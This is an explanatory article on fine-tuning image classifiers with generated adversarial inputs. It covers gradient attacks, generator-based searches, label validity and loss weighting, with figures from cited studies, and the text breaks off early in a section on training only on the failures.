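# Fine-tuning image classifiers on generated adversarial inputs

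## What does it mean to fine-tune a classifier on generated adversarial inputs?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for photographs, or the ten digits for scanned numerals. Classifiers that score well on ordinary test images still misclassify some images that a person would find easy. Researchers can produce these failures deliberately by searching for a change to an image that alters the classifier's output while a person would still give the image its intended label. The changed image is a generated adversarial input, which most of the literature calls an "adversarial example". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines this as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, with the aim of getting a wrong output. For example, a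 person may see the same panda in the original and changed images while the classifier assigns them to different classes.

Fine-tuning a classifier on generated adversarial images means adding them, with their correct labels, to its training data and training it a little longer. The hope is that it will then classify those images and similar ones correctly. The hard part is knowing how similar other images must be for this to help.

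### How training works

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for each class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. Networks vary widely in size. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) worked with a digit classifier of 3,246 adjustable parameters and an object classifier of 33.7 million.

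Training sets the weights. It needs labelled images and a loss function, which turns the gap between the network's output and the correct label into a number. Under the common cross-entropy loss, that number is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.02 costs about 3.9. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient: for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. Training moves each weight a small step the other way:

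new w = w − α × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each step normally uses one batch, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the set of examples in one training iteration. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so an epoch takes 600 steps with batches of 100.

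This procedure minimizes the loss only on the training images, so the network can overfit, fitting those images well but doing badly on new ones. Practitioners therefore divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to update the weights, the validation set to make choices such as the learning rate or the number of epochs, and the test set (10,000 further digits in MNIST) to estimate final performance. That estimate is valid only if the test images have not influenced any earlier step.

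Keeping test data separate is difficult when repairing a model, because people find the errors they want to fix in the test set. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) points out that some published methods use part of the test data for the fixing itself, or evaluate on the test set where they should use a validation set. Only held-out images, which nobody has used to find failures, to train or to choose between models, can show whether a repair worked.

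### Fine-tuning and retraining

There are two ways to train on newly found failures. Retraining means training again on the enlarged training set, either from scratch or for further full passes. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) point out in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that even SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, takes days or weeks to train, and that the original images may no longer be available, for example because they were private medical records or because someone lost them. Fine-tuning starts from the network's existing weights and continues for a short time, usually with a lower learning rate and often on a much smaller set of images. It takes less computation than retraining but carries a greater risk of what Sotoudeh and Thakur call drawdown, in which accuracy on the original kind of image falls as accuracy on the new images rises. Both methods also depend heavily on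 settings such as the learning rate, and a failed attempt does not prove that other settings would fail too.

"Fine-tuning" covers different procedures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, trained for five extra epochs on only the altered images, at half the previous learning rate. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, added the generated images to the original ones and continued training at a reduced rate. Keeping the original images limits drawdown, the loss of accuracy on unaltered images, so the two procedures may have different side effects.

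### One digit through the loop

The search for adversarial inputs starts from a seed image, such as a scanned 3 from the MNIST training set that a trained classifier reads correctly. A generator, meaning any procedure that produces images the classifier gets wrong, then alters the seed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe one of the simplest generators in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, and shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. On a scale where 0 is blank paper and 1 is full ink, they shifted pixels by 0.25, which leaves a digit easy to read but greatly increases the classifier's errors because 784 small shifts add up. A simple linear classifier that they trained to tell 3s from 7s was wrong on 1.6% of ordinary digits and on 99%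 of the altered ones.

Suppose the classifier now predicts 7 for the altered 3 and gives the class 3 a probability of only 0.02. The image needs a label before it can be used for training, and the usual shortcut is to copy the seed's label. This is safe only if the altered image still shows a 3, a property known as label preservation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues illustrated the danger by altering a 1 more and more strongly in the direction of a 7. Changes that large can turn one digit into another, and when the researchers fine-tuned a network on over-altered digits, it became less resistant to small alterations.

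To fine-tune the classifier, we add the altered 3 to the training images with the label 3. Its loss is 3.9, far above that of a digit the model already classifies confidently, so it contributes a large gradient, and the next updates shift the weights to raise the probability of 3 for this image. After a few passes, that probability might be 0.9. We then test the classifier again on this image and others.

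Many versions of the loop repeat. The generator computed its pixel shifts from the old weights, so once the weights have changed, a new search may well find another way to make the model misclassify the same 3. Yang and colleagues' algorithm splits the training images into portions, alters the images in one portion, selects from those the current model gets wrong, and retrains on them together with the earlier data. It then attacks the new model with the next portion. Bastani and colleagues also worked in rounds, starting each one from the original images so that alterations did not accumulate.

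### Where the idea came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and sample they tested, they found a slightly altered copy that was hard to tell from the original by eye but that the network misclassified. A fairly large share of these copies also fooled networks with other designs, or networks trained on a separate half of the data. The researchers concluded that the failures were not just accidents of one training run, and that training on these copies might help. They compared this to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision practice of finding the training images a model gets wrong and giving them more emphasis in another round of training.

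Their test of the idea was small. A network trained on ordinary digits mixed with a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples had a test error below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with a standard penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. The gain appeared only when they generated adversarial versions of the signals inside the network, layer by layer, so the result is weaker evidence for training on altered images than it first appears.

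The search was also slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues devised their one-step generator partly to get round this. They trained on a loss that gave equal weight to ordinary digits and altered copies, and regenerated the copies against the network's current weights throughout training. The test error on MNIST fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network, the validation error on ordinary digits levelled off and no longer showed when to stop. They switched to the validation error on altered digits, which was still changing, and reached an average test error of 0.782%. Goodfellow and colleagues trained these networks from scratch. A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned already trained networks on altered images, which is what the procedure means today.

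A second line of work began in software engineering. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested neural networks as if they were programs, treating an image that makes a network fail as evidence of a bug and training on that image as the fix. They measured how many neurons a set of images activates, much as software engineers measure how much of the code a set of tests runs. Their tool looks for images on which several independently built networks disagree and uses the majority's answer as the label, so no person has to check each one. To fix the failures, they added 100 such images to the 60,000 in MNIST and retrained for five epochs.

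Later papers kept this vocabulary. Yang and colleagues extend it to regression testing, in which programmers check that a change has not broken anything that used to work. For a classifier, the equivalent is to run the retrained model on the original, unaltered images. You and colleagues collected 36 methods of what they call model fixing, which they define as taking a model and a set of inputs it mispredicts and producing a new model that gets those inputs right.

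### Why a weight update is not a patch

A programmer who fixes a bug usually edits the few lines responsible, and inputs that never reach those lines behave as before. A classifier has no such lines, so changing one weight can alter its output on many inputs. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) quotes a slogan for this, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example using a toy network with one input, three hidden neurons and one output. When they change a single weight from 1 to 2, the output changes for every input above 0.5, which is half of the range they consider, −1 to 2. In a real classifier, a gradient step normally changes all the weights at once, and every image passes through most of them.

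One response is to change fewer weights. *Arachne* (2019) describes a method that finds the weights connected with a particular error and searches for better values for only those. In a comparison, retraining reached higher overall accuracy but changed many more of the answers that had been right. However, *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that limiting how many weights are edited doesn't limit the effect on the network's answers, since even one weight can affect its answers on every input.

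*PRUNE* (2025) notes that chance also affects both retraining and fine-tuning. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their larger network five times, changing only the random numbers used to set the starting weights and choose the batches. Four runs had a test error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%. Two versions of a classifier can therefore disagree on some images for reasons unrelated to the repair. Such changes in individual predictions are called churn.

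The analogy with fixing a bug also misleads about what counts as a repair. A programmer who understands a bug corrects the rule behind it, which fixes every input that rule governs. A gradient step lowers the loss on the images supplied. Whether it also corrects anything more general has to be tested, and the result can differ from one kind of image to another.

### Four groups of images

Claims that fine-tuning "improved" a classifier may refer to any of four groups of images.

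The generated images used in training are the easiest for the classifier to get right. For the altered 3, success means that the classifier now classifies that image as a 3, after training on it several times with its label. The definition of fixing in You et al. requires only this, since it covers only the given set of mispredictions. Sotoudeh and Thakur call correct answers on the given images efficacy, and separately require generalization, which means correct answers on similar images.

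A harder test uses new images from the same generator, made by altering digits that were not used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of altered test digits without adversarial training and 17.9% with it. The 17.9% is for digits altered to attack the adversarially trained network itself. That network misclassified a similar share, 19.6%, of digits altered to attack the original network, but the two error rates can differ, so a report should make clear which it gives.

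Images from other generators might include a 3 that someone has rotated or blurred, or one altered by a more thorough search. These are kept separate because, as Bastani and colleagues pointed out, a test that uses the same algorithm as the training will not reveal whether the network has overfitted to that algorithm. They fine-tuned a digit classifier for two rounds on images from Szegedy and colleagues' search. The share of test digits with a nearby copy that the classifier gets wrong fell from 1.32% to 0.99% when measured with that search, and from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with their own, more sensitive search.

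The last group is real images that the classifier misclassified, and it is often the one people care about. One example is a hurried handwritten 3 that the classifier took for an 8. Another is a photograph of a fox squirrel, reproduced by Sotoudeh and Thakur, that SqueezeNet labelled a sea lion with 99% confidence. The photograph comes from the confusingly named Natural Adversarial Examples, a collection of unaltered images, of which SqueezeNet classified 18% correctly. No generator made these images, so success on generated images is at best indirect evidence about them. Overall test accuracy is also indirect evidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues' test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, the new network made about ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits, but that net figure doesn't show how many of the original 94 or so mistakes it corrected.

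## How are images that a classifier gets wrong generated, and are their labels right?

A generator has to find an image that the classifier gets wrong and supply the label for training on it. Software testers call the labelling part the oracle problem. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that existing generators assume the seed image's label still holds after the image is changed. A generator that is allowed to change an image a lot finds more failures, but in some of them the image now shows something else, so the classifier is right.

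### Gradient attacks

The generator that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits, which shifts every pixel once by the same amount, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Its formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where x is the seed image, y is its label, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function turns each entry of that gradient into +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by exactly ε, whether its gradient is large or small.

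To illustrate one step, suppose a classifier distinguishes 3 from 7 using four pixels, a, b, c and d. It computes a score, s = 2a − 3b + c − d, and converts it into a probability of 3 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An image labeled 3 with pixels (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) has a score of 1.7 and a 0.85 probability of being a 3. Raising the loss means lowering the score, so pixels with positive weights go down and pixels with negative weights go up. Changing each pixel by ε = 0.25 gives (0.65, 0.45, 0.35, 0.35), which lowers the score by 0.25 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 1) = 1.75, to −0.05. The probability of a 3 falls to 0.49, so the classifier now predicts 7. In a real image, far more pixels contribute to that sum, so a much smaller ε can be enough.

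An attacker can also choose which wrong class the classifier should predict. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted form, x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), where t is the class the attacker wants. The perturbation is subtracted to lower the loss for t, instead of added to raise the loss for the correct label.

FGSM needs only one pass of backpropagation per image, so it is fast enough to alter a whole training set. The tradeoff is a weaker attack, which succeeds relatively rarely when ε is small, according to *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). When it does succeed, the classifier can be highly confident in its wrong answer. For example, one of the digit networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

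The weakness comes from computing the gradient only once, at the seed. The loss may bend before the image has moved the full distance ε. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), describe a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues that takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most widely used gradient attack, follows the same rule, usually from a random starting point near the seed:

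xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The clip operation moves any pixel that differs from its seed value by more than ε back to that limit, and keeps all pixels between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a pixel starts at 0.60, with ε = 0.25 and α = 0.1, and for simplicity the attack starts from the seed itself. If every step lowers the pixel, it goes to 0.50, then 0.40, and then 0.35, because the limit stops it from reaching 0.30. If the gradient changes sign after the first step, the second step returns the pixel to 0.60. On the four-pixel classifier, PGD would end at the same point as FGSM because the gradient signs never change. In a deep network the signs do change, and PGD can change direction when they do.

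### Searching over transformations

A gradient attack can change any pixel in any direction within a set limit, and the resulting patterns rarely occur in photographs. Riccio and Tonella say a camera would produce them only if it malfunctioned, and consider them more relevant to security than to ordinary testing. Another approach searches only for changes that do happen to photographs.

DeepXplore, the testing tool by Pei and colleagues, has three such limits for images. The lighting rule only lets the tool brighten or darken all pixels by the same amount. One occlusion rule confines the change to a single rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens, and another darkens several tiny patches, like dirt on the lens. The tool still follows a gradient, but it edits the gradient before each step so that the change obeys the rule.

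DeepXplore needs several separately trained classifiers and a seed image that all of them assign to the same class, c. It picks one classifier, j, at random and changes the image step by step to increase

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that classifier k gives to class c. The sum grows when the other classifiers hold on to their answer, and the λ₁ term grows when classifier j moves away from it. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of a neuron that no image has yet activated, so the search also tends to raise neuron coverage: the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one image. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. The search stops when classifier j disagrees with the others.

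Pei and colleagues changed only the lighting in 2,000 seed images per classifier. They found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each of three digit classifiers and more than 1,960 for each of three classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. The seeds came from the test sets, so anyone who trains on the resulting images can no longer treat those test images as held out.

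The benefit of the coverage term is less clear. In three runs on MNIST, adding it raised coverage by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points and reduced the number of failures found, in one case from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues argue that the term made the failures more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average pixel distance between the generated images and their seed. A larger distance may mean more varied images or only bigger changes, which are more likely to make the label wrong.

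The objective makes the majority vote that supplies the label less reliable, because the search is designed to raise the other classifiers' confidence in c and so partly causes their agreement. Classifiers also share mistakes, as Szegedy and colleagues found.

Xie and colleagues' *DeepHunter* (2018) is a fuzzer, a program that tests a system by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs. It transforms images at random instead of following a gradient. Four of its eight transformations change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and the other four move pixels (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), DeepHunter maintains a pool of image batches to work from and uses coverage measurements from the network as feedback.

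*DeepHunter* argues that its labels remain right because one transformation, with suitable settings, leaves an image's meaning unchanged. It acknowledges that larger changes expose more failures but also produce more meaningless images. The settings matter because, for example, a 6 turned by 10 degrees is still a 6, but turned by 180 degrees it is a 9. Small changes can also add up if a fuzzer keeps altering images it has already altered.

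Riccio and Tonella's earlier tool, DeepJanus, changes the strokes of a digit. It converts the scan into a line drawing, moves the points that control the curves, and turns the drawing back into pixels. With suitable limits, the results still look like handwriting, but the method needs a good model for drawing its subject, which is much easier to build for digits than for dogs.

### Searching inside a generative model

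A generative model produces new images that resemble its training set. It turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and similar vectors usually give similar images. A search that changes the latent vector can therefore alter the slant of a digit or the colour of an animal instead of separate pixels. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder rebuilds the image from it, so a search can start from any real image. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which makes images from random latent vectors, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones.

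In *Defuse*, a 2021 workshop paper, Slack, Kenthapadi and Rauschmayr used a VAE. They encode each training image, add a little random noise to its latent vector, decode the result, and keep the new image if the classifier's prediction differs from the original label. They then cluster the latent vectors of these failures with a Gaussian mixture model, which represents each cluster as a Gaussian distribution. Researchers can draw any number of new images from each distribution, so one kind of failure, such as 8s that the classifier reads as 3s, yields hundreds of examples. On MNIST the procedure found 44 clusters, and human labellers confirmed 19 of them as regions where the classifier was mostly wrong. The researchers drew 256 images from each confirmed region for fine-tuning and another 256 for testing.

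A different option is to change the generative model itself until it produces failures. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, began with a GAN that draws a digit of any requested class y, and continued training it with an extra loss:

f(x̂)_y − max_{c≠y} f(x̂)_c

Here x̂ is the generated image and f(x̂)_c is the classifier's confidence in class c. The value is negative when the classifier prefers a wrong class, so lowering it makes the generator produce images that the classifier gets wrong. This conflicts with the ordinary GAN loss, which keeps the images realistic. When Dunn and colleagues trained a new GAN on both losses at once, their gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions.

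The researchers eased the conflict by training the GAN on realism alone before adding the fooling loss. They also let that loss fade once the classifier scored a wrong class above the correct one, and applied it at only a random share of steps. The resulting digits are not slightly altered copies of real ones. In ten that the researchers checked, the nearest training image differed by 0.84 in at least one pixel, compared with about 0.1 for a typical pixel attack. The method also worked on ImageNet, where a fine-tuned GAN fooled its target more than 99% of the time after 40 gradient steps. However, image quality fell sharply, with Inception Score, a common automatic measure, typically dropping from 70 to 12.

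Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, stay closer to real photographs. Their method, Adversarial Pivotal Tuning (APT), begins with an ImageNet photograph that the classifier gets right and a pretrained GAN, StyleGAN-XL. It first searches for the latent code from which the GAN best reproduces the photograph. The copy is close but imperfect. APT then fixes that code and adjusts the generator's weights to minimize

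L_APT = L_rec + λ_CE · L_CE + λ_PG · L_PG

The reconstruction loss, L_rec, measures how far the new image is from the photograph, both pixel by pixel and by a perceptual distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. The fooling loss, L_CE, is the classifier's cross-entropy loss for a randomly chosen wrong class, so it falls as the classifier gives that class a higher probability. The realism loss, L_PG, comes from the GAN's discriminators. The process stops when the image reaches a set distance from the photograph. Christensen and colleagues chose 0.2 because they found that it avoided changing the image's true class.

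In the researchers' examples, APT removed a mantis's eye, recoloured a crab's tail and erased the lettering on an airship. Adjusting the generator's weights matters for whether the label still fits the altered image. The researchers compared originals and altered versions with CLIP, a separate model that places images with similar content close together. The similarity was 91.6 for the full method, 71.0 without the realism loss, and 63.9 when they searched only over latent codes and left the generator's weights fixed. APT takes about five minutes per image, so a set of 50,000 would need more than 4,000 computing hours, though the work can run in parallel.

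### Diffusion models and text prompts

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps, and some versions follow a text prompt as they do so. A model that follows a prompt doesn't need a seed image, because the label is the class that the prompt names.

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used Imagen, a text-to-image model, to generate many images from prompts such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". They collected the images that a standard ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, got wrong, grouped similar ones, and had a captioning model describe them. They treated each caption as a hypothesis about the cause of the failure and tested it by generating new images from the caption. If the classifier got these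 wrong more often than images from the plain prompt, the caption had identified a weakness. They then shortened the caption to find out which part mattered.

For flies, the important part of the prompt was "it is on a flower", which raised the overall failure rate from 0.48% to 4.11% and the rate at which the classifier mistook a fly for a bee from 0.0014% to 0.72%, a 497-fold increase. Finding such rare errors takes many images, and the plain fly prompt alone needed 1.4 million. Wiles and colleagues then collected 30 real photographs per query from Google Image Search. The classifier mistook none of the 30 ordinary flies for bees, but it mistook two of the 30 flies on flowers. It mistook none of the ordinary crayfish for a chainlink fence, but it mistook four of the crayfish in nets. These numbers are small, but the errors follow the same pattern as those on the generated images.

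Wiles and colleagues sampled images until the classifier got some wrong. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, instead steer the diffusion model towards images that the classifier gets wrong. Their method, HyNeA, leaves the original model unchanged and adds a trainable copy of some of its layers. The connections between the copy and the original start at zero, so the copy has no effect at first. HyNeA generates an ordinary image, such as one of a pizza, and feeds the classifier's prediction into the copy as a control signal. It then trains the copy to minimise the sum of the pixel distance from the first image and the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong class.

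The gradient has to pass back through every cleaning step, which uses a lot of memory, but the search is short. On ImageNet classes, HyNeA needed 17 to 25 classifier evaluations per image on average, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry, a method that mixes latent vectors in a GAN. Every image HyNeA produced fooled its classifier, and each took one to two minutes to make on average.

### How hard are the generated images?

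Christensen and colleagues tested APT and PGD on PRIME-ResNet50, a classifier trained to withstand image corruptions. They used 3,000 ImageNet validation photographs, three per class. The classifier correctly classified 77.1% of the real photographs, 57.7% of the APT versions and 2.4% of the PGD versions.

By this measure PGD images are far harder, but the difference comes partly from the rules of each search. APT must keep its images realistic and stops at its distance limit, often before the classifier's prediction has changed. PGD only has to keep each pixel within ε of its starting value. The comparison also changes when the images are tested on other networks. With changes of equal size, PGD images fooled PRIME-ResNet50, the network they were made to attack, 99.6% of the time, but they fooled ViT-L16 only 13.6% of the time and RegNetX16 only 35.2%. APT images fooled PRIME-ResNet50 33.7%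 of the time, ViT-L16 16.1% and RegNetX16 21.3%. PGD's near-perfect score therefore depends heavily on the details of the network it attacked, so very low accuracy on a generated set does not by itself make that set good training material.

Images generated from a plain text prompt can be easier to classify than real ones. The ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues tested failed on 0.48% of generated flies but on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set. They suggest that the generator draws typical, conservative examples. The failure rate for generated flies on flowers was higher, at 4.11%, but still below the rate for the real photographs.

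### Are the labels right?

A search can turn a 3 into something that people read as an 8. If the classifier gives 8 a probability of 0.97 and 3 a probability of 0.01, but the image keeps the label 3, its loss is 4.6 and the next update moves the weights towards classifying such 8s as 3s. The loss is largest when the classifier gives the label a very low probability, so a mislabelled image that the classifier confidently gets right causes one of the strongest updates in its batch. This may be why over-altered digits did harm in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' experiment.

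Wrong labels are also more common among the collected failures than among all the generated images. Suppose that a generator makes 1,000 images and 10 of them show the wrong object. If the classifier names those 10 objects correctly, its answers differ from the intended labels and count as failures. If it also misclassifies 1% of the other 990 images, about half of the collected failures have wrong labels, compared with 1% of all the images. Wiles and colleagues found that their text-to-image model drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even for unambiguous prompts, compared with classifier failure rates of 0.1% to 1% on their plain prompts. They limited the problem by counting a failure only when at least one of the classifier's top three answers was well away from the intended class, but that rule does not exclude images of a wrong object that the classifier names correctly.

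Riccio and Tonella distinguish label preservation from validity, a weaker property. An image is valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's list, even if the seed had a different label. A photograph of a car is not valid for a classifier of animals, although the classifier will still name an animal. If a 3 is edited until it looks like an 8, the image is valid for a digit classifier, but the original label is now wrong. Neither property requires realism, since a heavily edited image of a dog may look strange but still be clearly recognizable as a dog.

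Riccio and Tonella tested five generators, including DeepXplore and DeepJanus, on three classification tasks, using 220 human assessors and two automatic validators. The automatic validators classified 84% of the generated images as valid and agreed with the human assessors in 78% of cases. These validators use a VAE trained on the classifier's training images. The VAE reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error marks an image as invalid. The error cannot show whether the label is right, because a VAE trained on digits will reconstruct a clean 8 equally well whether its label is 8 or 3. Riccio and Tonella found that the generators did not always preserve the label.

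Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured both properties on images that a classifier got wrong. They ran the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, so that the generative model was the main difference. For each task they made 100 starting images with each model and dropped those that the classifier already got wrong. A genetic algorithm then altered the latent vectors, kept the ones that brought the classifier closest to an error, and recombined them until the classifier got an image wrong or 250 rounds had passed. Two people then assigned a class to each misclassified image or rejected it, and an image was valid only if both gave it a class from the task.

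The table gives the number of failing images that were valid and kept their label, out of all failing images. These results are for the larger of the two search steps that Maryam and colleagues tried. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
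| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

In total, 687 of the 1,104 failing images were valid, and 363 (33%) also kept their label. With smaller steps, the share was 38%. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because images on which the two assessors disagreed do not count toward them. Still, someone who fine-tuned on these failures with their intended labels would be using many labels that people had not confirmed, including nearly all of those on SVHN.

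The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and produced the most usable images on ImageNet, but it was worst on both digit datasets. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it did poorly on MNIST because it was trained on colour images before they adapted it to grey digits. The VAE's high shares on ImageNet are based on few images, since the classifier initially recognized only 14 of its 100 teddy bears and 25 of its 100 pizzas.

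Dunn and colleagues obtained much better labels on digits. They asked paid workers to classify the images that had fooled the classifier. The workers saw the intended digit in 80% of the images that fooled a network with mathematically guaranteed resistance to small pixel changes, and in 90% of those that fooled an ordinary network. The difference is probably because the resistant network is harder to fool, so the generator has to move further from normal digits. Without the extra training, the GAN produced far fewer failures, and only 66% of those had the intended label. This is consistent with the generator's drawing errors making up a larger share of the failures when it rarely fools the classifier.

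The APT study reports similar figures for photographs, but they cover all the altered images, not only those that fooled the classifier. Christensen and colleagues showed 25 people 40 altered images and asked them to name the class. People were right on 90% of the APT images and 95% of the real photographs, a difference of two images. They were right on 12.5% of the images from a rival method that searched only the latent space of the same GAN. This is good evidence that APT usually leaves the class recognizable. However, only 13 of the 40 APT images (32.5%) fooled the classifier, and those would matter most for repairing it. The share of the 13 with a correct label could be anywhere from 69% to 100%, depending on how many of the four misnamed images were among them.

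To evaluate HyNeA, Weissl and colleagues showed people only images that the classifier got wrong and asked whether the original class was present. They answered yes for 79% of HyNeA's images, 29% of Mimicry's and 46% of those from a diffusion model with a genetic search much like the one in the 2024 benchmark. Each of the twenty participants saw one of two batches, and agreement among them was only fair. The 46% is based on four images, because that method could generate only two of the ten classes. The methods also used different image generators, so some of HyNeA's advantage may come from its newer diffusion model.

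These percentages are not directly comparable, because judging whether a pizza is present is easier than choosing the class from a list, and requiring two assessors to agree is stricter than taking an average. A useful measure of label quality is how many of the images that fooled the classifier would get the intended label from people who had not been shown it.

The most direct remedy for wrong labels is to have people label the images before training. Slack and colleagues reduced the work by labelling clusters. Five workers labelled each of ten images from a cluster, with "None of the above" as an option, and the majority answer became the label of every image drawn from that cluster. The researchers labelled German traffic signs themselves because the task needs specialist knowledge. SafeFix, a newer repair method, instead uses a model that takes both images and text to discard images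 that no longer match their label.

Human labels can be unreliable too, especially where the classifier fails. On MNIST, an average of 79% of workers chose the majority label for images inside the regions of error, compared with 87% for other failing images. For house numbers, the figures were 67% and 83%. People also disagree about some of the images that a classifier gets wrong, and for those the majority label may be little better than a guess.

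## How are the generated images used in training?

Once a set of generated images has reliable labels, the usual way to train on them is to give them their own term in the loss. Slack and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on

L_total = L_ordinary + λ · L_generated

Here L_ordinary is the average cross-entropy loss on the original training images, L_generated is the average loss on the generated ones, and λ is a weight the developer chooses. The generated images have no effect when λ = 0. As λ grows, each update depends more on them and less on the original images.

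### Why the weight matters

Generated images usually make up a small fraction of the training set. Pei and colleagues added only 100 of them to the 60,000 digits in MNIST. If training samples all 60,100 images evenly, a batch of 128 contains 128 × 100 / 60,100 ≈ 0.21 generated images on average, so about four in five updates use none.

With λ = 1 in the mixed loss, the 100 generated images together count as much as the 60,000 ordinary ones, so each counts as much as 600 ordinary digits. With λ = 0.1, each still counts as much as 60. Sampling all images equally often corresponds to a λ of about 0.0017.

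These ratios understate the early influence of a failure, because a misclassified image has a larger gradient than one the classifier gets right. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability given to that class. The altered 3 that the classifier read as a 7 had p = 0.02, so its gradient has size 0.98, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary digit with p = 0.99. In a batch with 127 such digits, the altered 3 contributes about three quarters as much as all the others together. Once its p has risen to 0.9, its gradient has size only 0.1. Sampling evenly can therefore correct a few failures, but slowly. A large λ corrects them quickly, but the network may simply memorize 100 images.

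Another option is to fix the number of generated images in each batch. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier in batches of 32, replacing 16 images in each with adversarial versions weighted 0.3 times as much as ordinary images. The generated images therefore carried 23% of the total weight (4.8 / 20.8). Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier given the two kinds equal weight and tried no other setting, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still weights them equally.

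Kurakin and colleagues also found that each batch should contain both ordinary and altered images. Their network used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network by their mean and variance over the current batch. A batch of only altered images may have different statistics from a batch of ordinary ones.

Slack and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and kept the model with the highest accuracy on ordinary images, using training accuracy for MNIST and validation accuracy for the other two datasets. This protects ordinary accuracy but ignores how many failures each λ corrected, so it favours a small λ when correcting failures lowers ordinary accuracy.

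### Fine-tuning on the failures alone

Fine-tuning on only the generated images takes the least compute. A hundred images that the classifier gets wrong fit in a single batch, so an epoch takes one update. The risk is forgetting, where the classifier becomes less accurate on ordinary images.

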